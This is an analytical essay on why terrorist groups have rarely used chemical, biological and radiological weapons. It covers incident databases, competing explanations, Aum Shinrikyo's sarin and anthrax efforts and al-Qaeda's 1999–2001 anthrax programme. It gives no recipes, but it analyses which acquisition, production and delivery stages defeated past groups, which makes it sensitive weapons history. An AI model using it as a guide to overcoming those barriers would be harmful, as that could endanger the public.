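# Why terrorists rarely use chemical, biological and radiological weapons: the practical barriers, al-Qaeda's programmes and the effect of AI

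## The weapons, the record of use and the proposed explanations

A chemical, biological or radiological (CBR) weapon harms people through a toxic chemical, a disease-causing organism or toxin, or radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion. Terrorist groups have sought such weapons for decades but have seldom used them, and most of their CBR attacks killed fewer people than a single gunman or truck bomber can. The reasons matter more now that AI systems can answer detailed questions about laboratory work. These systems might supply knowledge that earlier groups lacked, but missing knowledge was only part of what stopped those groups.

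An agent is the chemical, organism, toxin or radioactive substance itself. In *WMD Terrorism*, Ackerman and Jacome (2018) define a weapon as an agent paired with a means of delivering it, and they attribute the scale of the harm almost entirely to how efficiently the delivery works. The distinction hardly matters for states, because those that make an agent nearly always develop the munition alongside it, but a small group can find delivery harder than all the earlier steps.

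Chemical agents poison people directly, and the harm they do depends heavily on the quantity used. They range from industrial chemicals such as chlorine, which are common but take large volumes to kill many people, to nerve agents such as sarin, which are far more toxic and far harder to make. Biological agents are either living organisms or toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Organisms can multiply in their victims and sometimes pass from one person to another, so in theory a small release could cause an epidemic. Toxins such as ricin neither infect nor spread, which limits how many people they can hurt, but researchers usually classify them as biological, and they make up about half the cases in that category. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material or expose people to it, and those that use explosives are called "dirty bombs". Radiological weapons contaminate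 places and frighten people, but Ackerman and Jacome expect only the largest and most complex of them to cause mass harm.

States have a longer record of using these weapons than terrorists do. Armies used mustard gas in the First World War, and the Syrian government used sarin repeatedly over five years of its civil war (Leitenberg, 2018, *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*). The question here is why groups and individuals outside any state's control have rarely used them.

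### The record in numbers

The fullest public count comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, summarises 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including plots and attempts to get material as well as attacks. (A few were attempts to get nuclear material, hence the common abbreviation CBRN.) In 284 of the events, someone carried out or attempted an attack. Binder counts 546 known deaths from the agents and at least 5,845 injuries. That averages fewer than two deaths per attack, but only 65 of the attacks caused any known death from the agent. Binder gives that share as 31.3 percent, although 65 of 284 is 23 percent.

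Chemical agents account for 83.5 percent of the attacks and biological agents for 9.9 percent, or 28 cases. Radiological attacks make up 1.7 percent, and the last was in 2009. The database contains no attacks or attempted attacks since 2011 with any biological agent other than a toxin.

Attempts to get a weapon were more varied than the attacks. Binder's percentages imply that chemical agents figured in about 456 of the 593 events and about 237 of the attacks, so roughly half of the chemical efforts led to an attempted attack. For biological agents, it was 28 out of about 132, or one in five. These figures are rough because 51 of the plots explored both types, but the overlap is too small to explain the gap.

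The Global Terrorism Database, also from START, is the better source for deaths by type of weapon. It covers terrorist attacks of every kind since 1970. In *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, Tin, Granholm and colleagues (2021) searched it up to the end of 2018 and found 390 such attacks, under 0.3 percent of all recorded terrorist attacks.

| Weapon | Attacks, 1970–2018 | Deaths | Non-fatal injuries |
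|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 347 | 921 | 13,361 |
| Biological | 31 | 9 | 806 |
| Radiological | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 caused 5,500 of those injuries. The radiological attacks were even weaker than the table suggests, since ten of the twelve used monazite, a mildly radioactive mineral, and none of them resembled the popular idea of a dirty bomb.

These numbers depend heavily on what their compilers chose to count. Binder counts only deaths caused by the agent. The Global Terrorism Database counts every victim and attacker who died in an incident, as Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* explains, so its chemical-weapon deaths include people killed by the blast of a bomb laced with chlorine. *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents turn to these weapons, notes that the database also omits plots that never became attacks.

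Totals for incidents and deaths are approximate, and disputed cases can change them substantially. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* used the same source as Tin and colleagues over a shorter period. It found fewer incidents (292) but an average of seven deaths in each, which implies about 2,000 deaths, compared with Tin and colleagues' 921. About two thirds of the 2,000 come from roughly six nerve-agent incidents. Tin and colleagues excluded ambiguous events, so the most likely reason for the gap is a few large attacks whose perpetrator or motive is unclear. Aydin (2020), in *Global Characteristics of Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Poison Use in Terrorist Attacks*, combined two databases and counted 446 events from 1970 to 2017.

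START's researchers work only from public sources, so their data depend on what gets reported. More than a fifth of their events are in the United States, in part because American courts publish so much. China's entries consist almost entirely of 22 events that its government attributed to a single group in 1998. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Sri Lanka, where terrorism is hard to separate from irregular warfare. Binder complains that researchers have confused the two for decades. A few organisations account for the peaks in the data: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Outside those peaks, the trend has been downward since about 2000, and every attack that START has recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia.

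The database also leaves out purely criminal poisonings. In a companion file on individual perpetrators, Binder found twelve people whose plots each killed five or more, with 203 victims in all. All twelve had criminal motives, and he could identify only one with an advanced education. Small-scale killing with CBR agents therefore does not always take a specialist, and any explanation of why terrorists rarely use them has to be consistent with that.

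CBR attacks have killed few people compared with conventional ones. On 11 March 2004 a jihadist cell set off ten bombs on commuter trains in Madrid and killed more than 190 people, over a third as many as CBR agents killed in all the attacks Binder counted across 35 years. The journalist Peter Bergen draws a similar contrast in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an article for CTC Sentinel (2026). Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and their sender, according to the FBI, was one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States. But terrorists may want more than deaths, and the letters also stopped mail deliveries and closed a Senate office building, which five shootings would not have done.

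### What forecasters expected

The Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters, six years apart, persuaded many people that a much worse attack was close. Leitenberg, an arms control scholar who doubted this at the time, recalls that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty event within five or ten years. He singles out the political scientist Graham Allison, and also criticises Senator Richard Lugar and Gary Ackerman for publishing surveys of what supposedly informed people expected. Adalja (2015) recalls in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that in 2008 the WMD Commission, a panel created by the US Congress, predicted an attack by 2013, most probably with a biological weapon.

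The year 2013 ended without the kind of large attack that forecasters had predicted, though small attacks continued throughout the period. START records twelve for 2010, nine of them in Afghanistan. In 2018 Ackerman himself, writing with Jacome, found that no non-state group had ever carried out an unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and they called some of the hype overblown. They reserve the term for weapons that cause catastrophic harm, beyond that of all but the largest conventional attacks.

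One quiet decade cannot show that the forecasters' warning was foolish, and governments spent heavily on prevention in the meantime. But Leitenberg criticised the assumptions behind the warnings as well as their dates. He found that the modellers who produced the official risk assessments of the period had run millions of simulated releases, varying the wind, temperature and humidity, but had assumed that the attackers already had an excellent product, without considering who could have made it.

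Past failure is also a weaker guide to the future than it seems. Ackerman and Jacome think that a single successful attack, even a lucky one, could inspire imitators by proving that it can be done. Bergen, who describes the history since 2001 as one of hype, still believes that AI and synthetic biology may break the pattern.

### Four stages, and two kinds of knowledge

To carry out an attack, a group must acquire materials, produce the agent, prepare it for use and deliver it to its victims. Each stage depends on the one before, so a failure at any stage is enough to stop the attack. For example, an attack would fail if a well-made device contained a harmless organism, or if a potent agent never left the laboratory, where it could harm only the people who made it.

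Suppose a group has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each of the four stages, and the stages are independent. Its chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. If outside help made one stage certain, the chance would double to 12.5 percent, and the group would still probably fail. These numbers are invented, and the stages are probably not independent, because a team that is competent at one stage tends to be competent at the others, and one police raid can end all four at once. Some groups also skip a stage, for example by using an existing industrial chemical instead of producing an agent. This partly explains why chemical attacks dominate the record.

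Most of the academic argument about why groups fail has been about knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as a formula, a protocol or a table of results. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice or by working beside someone skilled, and that text conveys poorly. An example is recognising from small signs that an experiment is going wrong and knowing what to try next. Adalja describes a "standard narrative" in which new techniques have simplified once-difficult experiments and dangerous organisms are everywhere in nature, so a biological weapon is easy to obtain. He admits he has presented this narrative many times in lectures, with a caution about tacit knowledge that he credits to the scholar Kathleen Vogel.

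The history of state programmes is the main evidence for taking the caution seriously. Guillemin (2006), in *Scientists and the history of biological weapons*, notes that the major twentieth-century programmes, in France, Japan, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, all depended on the active leadership of biological and medical scientists. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. If trained staff and the scientific literature were enough, these programmes should have run smoothly.

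Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied the American and Soviet programmes and concluded that having the information and the experts did not guarantee a weapon. Much depended on what she calls intangible factors: how managers organised the work, whether interdependent teams could talk to one another, and what pressures came from outside. Particular people and groups held the know-how, and they passed it on only by working together. The chapter titles of her later book, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), describe the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet one as "failed integration". Reviewers in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for security scholars, described how central planning, shortages and secrecy led some Soviet staff to fake their results.

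She found the same constraints in the small programmes of South Africa and of Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin killed 13 people in Tokyo after years of well-funded work. Her most important point about terrorists is that secrecy gives their cells, which already have the fewest people, the worst conditions for learning. A hidden programme cannot advertise for staff, consult an outside specialist or let its members compare notes freely, which is how know-how usually spreads.

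One objection is that the superpowers wanted arsenals that would perform predictably in war, while a terrorist who would settle for a few dozen deaths needs nothing so reliable. Both states also eventually built biological weapons, so their history is better evidence of delay and waste than of impossibility. The lesson applies best to groups that aimed at mass casualties, and more to biological weapons than to chemical ones, which are simpler. It may also become outdated. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, and experts dispute whether AI will erode more of it.

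In that dispute, uplift means how much more a person can do with AI than with other available resources. Marginal uplift is how much AI alone changes the chance or scale of a successful attack.

### Four explanations

Technical difficulty is only one proposed explanation for why terrorists have rarely used these weapons. Police forces and armies may have disrupted their efforts early, leaders may have deliberately held back, or groups may have preferred guns and bombs. Incident counts cannot show which explanation is right, because they do not record what prevented the attacks that never happened. Binder suspects that researchers could learn more about terrorists' capabilities from failed and abandoned plots than from successful attacks.

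The argument that difficulty explains the rarity of these attacks starts from the finding that the people in the database generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills. Leitenberg reduces the biological requirements to two, a genuinely dangerous organism and people competent to work with it, and thinks their absence explains the best-known failures. A lack of general education does not seem to be the problem. START could establish the schooling of only 148 of its 541 individual perpetrators, but 105 of those 148 had at least some university education. If difficulty is the explanation, there should be cases of groups that had time, money and a safe place to work but whose agents or devices still did not function.

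If disruption explains the rarity of these attacks, the record should show plots that were progressing until somebody stopped them. START lists 309 events that never became attacks, and Binder observes that changes in their number seem to follow surges in enforcement. The plotters clearly gave up on their own in only 32 cases. But the data are bound to overstate the share of plots that the authorities stopped, because an arrest leads to a trial and newspaper reports, while a plotter who loses interest usually leaves no trace.

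A group may show restraint because it fears retaliation, the loss of supporters or the moral stain. Ackerman and Jacome acknowledge that deterrence theory fits terrorists poorly, since they often have no territory to strike back at, but they argue that radiological attacks are rare partly because they promise few deaths in exchange for a severe response. They also argue that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, would be better placed than any Sunni jihadist group to mount a mass-casualty attack, because it has money, global networks and technical help from Iran, but that it has no present motive to do so. An order from a group's leaders to shelve a weapon that it had, or could realistically have had, would be good evidence of restraint. The absence of an attempt is weak evidence, because the group might not have succeeded if it had tried.

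The remaining explanation is that terrorists prefer other weapons. Ackerman and Jacome describe most terrorists as conservative and imitative in their choice of weapons, and Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel cites other researchers who find that they favour accessible, reliable technology. Some of the abandoned plots fit this explanation. Of the 32 that Binder lists, at least 12 turned into conventional plots. A British couple began planning a ricin attack in 2016 and switched to a bomb. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell dropped a chemical plan, then tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft. The police stopped the cell after it returned to the chemical plan.

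The Sydney case also shows how hard it is to separate the four explanations in practice. Police pressure forces a group into secrecy, which slows learning, so disruption can cause technical difficulty even without an arrest. Preference also overlaps with difficulty, since bombs are more reliable largely because CBR weapons are so hard to get right. Preference is the better explanation if a group dropped the unconventional plan before running into trouble, but if it turned to bombs only after months of failed laboratory work, the preference may just be a result of that failure.

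## Aum Shinrikyo, 1990 to 1995: money and scientists, limited results

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a good test of whether technical difficulty explains why terrorists rarely use these weapons, since it had money, scientists and a safe place to work. Before it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, it had used or tried to use biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against eleven. As far as anyone knows, the biological attacks hurt nobody. Its two large sarin attacks killed 22 people.

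The target counts come from *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of Danzig, Sageman and colleagues' 2012 study *Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed cult members in prison, some of them on death row. Interviews lasted an hour at most, the prison allowed no recording, and the head of the biological programme, Seiichi Endo, did not talk to them. Much of the biological story therefore rests on what his colleagues remembered 15 to 20 years later. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* analyses that programme in detail, but he worked on the early stages of the Danzig study and draws on its interviews, so his agreement does not independently confirm its account.

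### Money, members and legal protection

Aum began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in 1984. It had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989 and, by Bleek's count, about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Members who joined its communes gave it everything they owned, and followers paid thousands of dollars for an initiation in which they drank Asahara's blood. The cult came to control about two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It also bought a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

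In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation. Officials had initially refused because parents complained that the cult had taken in their under-age children, but they gave way after Aum's members badgered them, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor. The status gave Aum tax benefits and legal protection against state interference. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, count that protection among the cult's advantages, along with its money and technology.

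By then Aum's leaders had covered up a follower's accidental death and murdered a friend of his who wanted to leave. In November 1989 they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Someone found an Aum badge in the family's home, but the police did not visit the cult until 16 days after the killings, when Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany.

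The people who ran the weapons work were well educated, though few had studied what the work required. Hideo Murai, who headed science in Aum's mock government, had a physics degree and had worked in research at a steel company. Endo had trained in agricultural and veterinary science and then begun doctoral research on viruses, but both of the agents he seriously pursued came from bacteria, and Bleek thinks he lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with them. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's personal doctor, had practised for about a year before he joined the commune. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, had the training that best matched his job.

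### The biological attempts

In February 1990 Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament, spending about $7 million. None won, and Asahara received 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. He decided the public was not worth saving and ordered his lieutenants to obtain botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that one of them had told him was the strongest in existence.

That same year they released large volumes of what they had made near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. There had been signs that the product was useless. A member had slipped into a production tank, nearly drowned and shown no symptoms afterwards. Nakagawa tested the liquid on thousands of mice and found no toxic effect, but some died anyway, which left him unsure.

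Bleek thinks the effort most likely failed because Aum never obtained or isolated bacteria that could make the toxin. Danzig and colleagues list five possible faults, from acquisition through to delivery, and conclude that some or all may have contributed. The failure did not obviously damage the cult. Asahara had told his followers that they could escape a coming disaster by attending a seminar on a distant island. About 1,000 people went, and many of them used the occasion to renounce their old lives and join the commune.

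Late in 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons facility on the land. But the cult's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled both their chemical and biological facilities.

When the biological work resumed in 1992, it focused on anthrax. What followed is better documented than the rest of the programme because a sample survived, and Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) reconstructed it in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. At the end of June 1993, people in the Kameido district of Tokyo began to complain of a foul smell from Aum's eight-storey headquarters, and on 1 July the local environmental office received 118 complaints. Aum refused to let officials inspect the building. The officials took a sample of fluid that had settled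 on the outside wall and refrigerated it, but did not test it for germs because they had no reason to suspect a weapon. Residents pressed Asahara until he agreed to stop and vacate the building. Members later testified that he had wanted an anthrax epidemic that would start a world war and leave him ruling the world.

The sample stayed in storage until a laboratory in Arizona examined it in 1999. It contained a strain of anthrax bacteria that Japanese vets use to vaccinate animals and that is generally harmless to healthy people. Takahashi's team also telephoned 39 medical practices serving the roughly 7,000 most exposed residents, and none recalled an anthrax case. Doctors may have forgotten cases after six years, but Japanese law required them to report anthrax, and official records contain no case linked to the release.

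The Kameido attack therefore failed at acquisition too. Takahashi and colleagues found further weaknesses in production and delivery, so even a dangerous strain might have done little harm. It is less clear why Aum used a vaccine strain. Analysts have variously suggested a clerical error, a trial run or sabotage. Two senior members told Danzig's team that the cult knew what it had and meant to turn it into something lethal, which Bleek considers almost certainly beyond its ability.

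Aum released more anthrax material in Tokyo that year. It also returned to botulinum toxin, attacking several individuals and a subway station. None of this is known to have injured anyone, and Bleek again suspects that the cult never had the right organism. Asahara concluded instead that the United States had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

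### Sarin

The chemical programme produced a working weapon. In 1993, Asahara ordered his lieutenants to develop sarin, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks (March 20, 1995)*. By mid-1994 they had enough to kill people.

On 27 June 1994 the cult released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. Fox News reported that its members were trying to kill the judges in a commercial dispute involving the cult, but that the wind shifted. The judges survived, and people in a nearby apartment building died. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives the toll as eight dead and 140 injured, based on trial records. The cult also used VX, another nerve agent, in several other attacks.

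On the morning of 20 March 1995, five senior members released sarin in five rush-hour carriages on three subway lines that pass through Tokyo's government district. Published death tolls range from 12 to 14. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* repeats the American State Department's figure of 12. The Japan Times (2020) reports that 13 victims had died by the end of 1996 and that a fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, died on 10 March 2020 after 25 years with severe brain damage. Japan's Ministry of Justice includes her death in its Japanese-language account, so 14 is the best current figure.

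The ministry also counts more than 5,800 injured, the number of people the government had recognised as eligible for compensation by March 2010. This count therefore depends on who applied and qualified. Journalists usually report more than 6,000, as in Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026).

Even Aum's sarin programme fell well short of its plans. The cult built a factory to make the agent in bulk. In the first edition of their study, Danzig and colleagues believed that the factory had produced a small amount, but they withdrew the claim after further interviews indicated that Aum had made substantial quantities in the laboratory and none at the plant. Delivery was also a persistent weakness, and the cult never found a way to spread any of its agents precisely.

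### What went wrong inside the organisation

About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the cult's most serious crimes, and the leadership also did most of the important weapons work. This kept the programmes secret but cut them off from almost everyone who might have helped, including skilled Aum members. Both times the cult wanted a dangerous organism, it avoided ordinary suppliers, probably because the police could have traced a purchase. If Bleek is right about where the biological programme failed, secrecy was a direct cause of the failure.

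Rank in Aum depended on devotion. Asahara promoted followers who endured harsh ascetic training and gave senior posts in the weapons programmes to people he trusted. Danzig and colleagues acknowledge that this hierarchy helped at the start, because one man could launch and fund a programme. But it left later decisions to people poorly placed to make them. A physicist, for example, worked under Endo on producing botulinum toxin.

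Aum treated doubters harshly. When Nakagawa became depressed after helping to murder the Sakamoto family, Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell just big enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told his interviewers that this had strengthened his trust in Asahara. The cult isolated or killed others who dissented, which probably discouraged members from reporting that months of work had produced nothing.

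Asahara was also impatient and easily distracted. The botulinum attacks came within months of the lost election. Bleek attributes the revival of the biological programme in 1992 to Asahara's whims more than to any outside event. In 1993 the cult began producing anthrax in quantity without any evidence that its strain was dangerous. Meanwhile, members took an interest in plasma guns and giant space mirrors, and several travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that causes earthquakes.

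Accidents were frequent in both programmes but did not deter anyone. Several members breathed in the anthrax material without ill effect. If it had been dangerous, Aum members would probably have been among its first victims.

The police were slow, but they held the programmes back more than they knew. Danzig and colleagues found that even occasional investigations, or just the expectation of one, seriously disrupted the weapons work. The clearest example is the dismantling in 1990, after which the biological programme did not restart for more than a year. But fear of a raid could also bring an attack forward. In early 1995 the Japanese media were reporting on the cult's possible crimes. The subway attack that followed was partly improvised, since, by the justice ministry's account, Asahara ordered it to head off the police search he expected.

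### Did Aum fail, or nearly succeed?

Many researchers take the case as proof that these weapons are hard to make and use. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that if a group with so much money and commitment could not make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, the requirements must be higher than many people had claimed. Pita and Gunaratna read the case the same way. Bleek gives the best argument for this view, which is that Aum probably failed to acquire the right organisms, would probably have struggled to grow them if it had, and would have reached few people with its crude delivery methods even if it had grown them.

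Aum's peculiarities seem to explain only part of its failure. Bleek says that the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task, and a more sensible group might have checked its strain before producing it by the ton. Such a group would also not have sent a delegation to look for an earthquake machine. But any terrorist group has to work in secret, with the problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same trade-off between secrecy and skill, and similar distortions from concentrated authority.

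They nonetheless draw a more worrying conclusion from the case than Rosenau does. Despite its mistakes, Aum persisted until it made a nerve agent that killed people. In a passage that Fox News quotes, they wrote that "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same". Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which a run of empty chambers is little guide to whether the next one is loaded. Nakagawa believed Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

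The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the pessimists rely mostly on evidence from the sarin programme and the optimists on evidence from the biological one. Danzig accepts the difference. He said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Tsuchiya was such a chemist, and the cult had a working agent about a year after Asahara's order. The biological programme ran on and off for longer and, as far as anyone can show, never got past acquisition. This record casts doubt on a rule of thumb in the Danzig study, which allows chemists weeks and biologists months.

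A more patient group could plausibly have done more harm with chemical weapons. A working factory would have given Aum far more sarin, though it would still have needed a better way of spreading it. But Nakagawa's few more years would have required the police to leave a conspicuous factory alone, and by January 1995 journalists were already closing in. Aum had lasted that long partly because of its legal status, and partly because nobody connected a murdered family, a stinking building in Kameido and the deaths in Matsumoto. A group that the authorities were already hunting could not count on being left alone for five years.

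George Tenet, the former director of the CIA, believed that the subway attack first interested al-Qaeda in weapons of this kind.

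## Al-Qaeda's biological programme, 1999 to 2001

Ayman al-Zawahiri, who took charge of al-Qaeda's biological work, gave a different account. In a message of 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, he wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because "the enemy" kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The message was about a book on the subject, most of which he had read. Al-Zawahiri, an Egyptian surgeon, had merged his own militant group with Osama bin Laden's al-Qaeda the year before, and he and bin Laden were both living in Afghanistan.

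Pita and Gunaratna quote the message at length in their Combating Terrorism Center article. The message came from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller claimed the computers had been stolen from the office of Atef, who was killed by an American air strike in November 2001. This evidence of their origin is weak, but the researchers who have written about the programme treat the files as genuine.

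Pita and Gunaratna think the warning al-Zawahiri had in mind may have come from William Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Leitenberg considers that claim greatly exaggerated. Tenet may still be partly right about the Tokyo attack, which was one reason American officials were so alarmed.

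Al-Zawahiri seems to have fully believed the warnings. He told Atef that these weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones, that the victims of a germ attack might not notice it for days, and that defending against it was very difficult. (Asahara, after his own failures, had decided that the Americans were exaggerating to waste his time.) But al-Zawahiri did not think he and Atef could do the work themselves. He wrote that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way", while the two of them carried on reading. A message from June 1999 repeated the point and proposed looking for qualified people in educational institutions. Aum had carelessly given its biological programme to a man trained in the wrong field.

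Wesley (2005) suggests in *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* that frustration with its attempts to buy uranium may have pushed al-Qaeda towards biological weapons around 1999. He describes several attempts in the 1990s, in some of which swindlers apparently cheated the group. Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, led the American government's effort after September 2001 to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), he argues that the leaders probably wanted anthrax as a substitute for a nuclear bomb they doubted they could get. Both men infer the motive from the order of events.

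### The "Yogurt" project

In May 1999 Atef and al-Zawahiri started a weapons project called al-Zabadi, Arabic for yogurt or curdled milk. Its budget was between $2,000 and $4,000, whereas Aum had spent millions.

Yogurt's budget may have little to do with anthrax, though it is often the first thing readers learn about al-Qaeda's biological programme. Pita and Gunaratna present Yogurt as the beginning of the biological work. Dass, in *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, treats it as a separate project on crude poisons and toxins, which training camps around Afghanistan ran with little supervision, while al-Zawahiri kept the anthrax work under his own control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD* (2008), al-Zawahiri chose an Egyptian known as Abu Khabab to run Yogurt. Abu Khabab was a chemical engineer, and Leitenberg describes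 the early effort as an attempt to make a nerve agent. The project was therefore probably mostly chemical, and its budget doesn't show what the anthrax programme cost. Other evidence shows that the anthrax work was also underfunded.

The files also contain conflicting opinions of how Yogurt was going. The Los Angeles Times found a claim in them that Abu Khabab had made "significant progress" within months. Leitenberg cites al-Zawahiri's view, after several months, that the effort and money had been wasted. This disagreement is a reason to be careful with any claim of success from inside these programmes, including the most important one about anthrax.

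### Rauf's letters

Al-Zawahiri found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at the Pakistan Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, a government body. George Tenet wrote in his memoir, in a passage reprinted as Scoop's *Excerpt*, that al-Zawahiri recruited Rauf in 1999 to set up a small laboratory in Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. Rauf's letters suggest that he was also to obtain a strain of anthrax bacteria capable of causing disease, and vaccine to protect the people working with it.

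Coalition forces found the letters in late 2001, in an unfinished laboratory near Kandahar and a nearby training camp. The American government released a censored version in 2004. The letters are the best evidence about the first phase of the programme, because Rauf wrote them at the time, to the man he was working for, and did not expect anyone else to read them.

He wrote the first from Europe in 1999. He had attended a conference on dangerous organisms, or at least obtained its papers, and had visited a high-containment laboratory, apparently in Britain. He reported on his efforts to get the strain and the vaccine, estimated the cost of equipping a laboratory, and complained that he had very little money.

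Al-Zawahiri believed that he was pursuing something as powerful as a nuclear weapon, but by the second letter Rauf, his chief scientist, had obtained neither the strain nor the vaccine, and the one culture he had found was harmless. Rauf wanted to try another country and asked al-Zawahiri for more funds. According to Leitenberg, who has studied the released pages closely, Rauf wrote that he would need at least his air fare.

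Rauf enclosed rough sketches of a laboratory, with the staff and supplies it would need, and advised al-Zawahiri that it would need a cover story. Leitenberg found nothing in these pages to suggest that Rauf had obtained any dangerous culture or that anyone had begun laboratory work. He also noted that Rauf, who had a doctorate, was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself. Rauf's notes allowed time to train someone else to do it. Even if he had found a strain, this would have been a serious weakness, because he was the person in the programme most likely to have the necessary tacit knowledge.

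The first phase therefore failed at acquisition, as Aum's anthrax work had. Aum went ahead with its harmless strain, but Rauf had the expertise to recognise that the culture available to him was useless, and he told his employer so.

Al-Zawahiri dismissed Rauf in 2000, unhappy with his results and attitude. Pita and Gunaratna learned this from members of the intelligence service that took part in Rauf's arrest and questioning. Pakistan's main intelligence agency detained him in December 2001 and released him in 2003, citing insufficient evidence that he had supported al-Qaeda. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the letters, and according to American accounts, he confessed.

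### Yazid Sufaat and the Kandahar laboratory

Al-Qaeda sought a replacement through Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied militant group in Southeast Asia. Atef asked Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, to find someone, and Mohammed passed the request to Jemaah Islamiyah's operational leader, Riduan Isamuddin, better known as Hambali. Hambali proposed Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian.

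Sufaat was a committed militant with a modest scientific record. Two of the future September 11 hijackers had stayed in his apartment in Kuala Lumpur, and he had helped Zacarias Moussaoui, another al-Qaeda recruit, to enter the United States. On Christmas Eve 2000 he took part in Jemaah Islamiyah's bombing of churches across Indonesia. He had a bachelor's degree from California State University in Sacramento and had been a captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps. Leitenberg reports that he worked there as a laboratory technician and later founded a company that tested blood and urine for drugs. Hambali nevertheless introduced him to al-Zawahiri as someone who could lead the biological weapons programme. According to Scoop's excerpt from Tenet, Sufaat called himself the programme's "CEO".

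Al-Zawahiri had replaced a scientist with a doctorate, whose commitment he came to doubt, with Sufaat, a trusted militant with a first degree. Asahara had also favoured loyalty over qualifications, though Sufaat, unlike Asahara's choice, had trained in roughly the right subject.

Accounts differ on how the two men's work was related. Pita and Gunaratna describe two phases, with Sufaat taking over after Rauf's dismissal. Mowatt-Larssen describes two parallel efforts. As the Deccan Herald reported in 2010, he wrote that al-Zawahiri hired the men to work separately on building a laboratory and acquiring deadly strains. He said that the two networks did not know about each other, that Rauf handled the equipment and premises, and that Sufaat began in early 1999. The dates fit Pita and Gunaratna's account better. Tenet put Sufaat's introduction to al-Zawahiri in 2000, and the 9/11 Commission, the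 official inquiry into the attacks, found that he did not start work on the programme until after the church bombings. If Mowatt-Larssen is right about the separation, it would have protected the programme from informers but prevented Sufaat from learning from the year Rauf had spent failing to find a strain.

It is also unclear where Sufaat worked and whether his laboratory was finished. Pita and Gunaratna place his work at a hospital in Kandahar. The 9/11 Commission reported that he spent several months of 2001 trying to cultivate anthrax in a laboratory he had helped to set up near the city's airport. American officials later showed reporters equipment from a laboratory that they said was still under construction, and Leitenberg doubts that the site was working yet. But Mowatt-Larssen believes that al-Zawahiri and Hambali inspected a completed laboratory in August 2001. There may have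 been more than one site, which would explain some of the disagreement.

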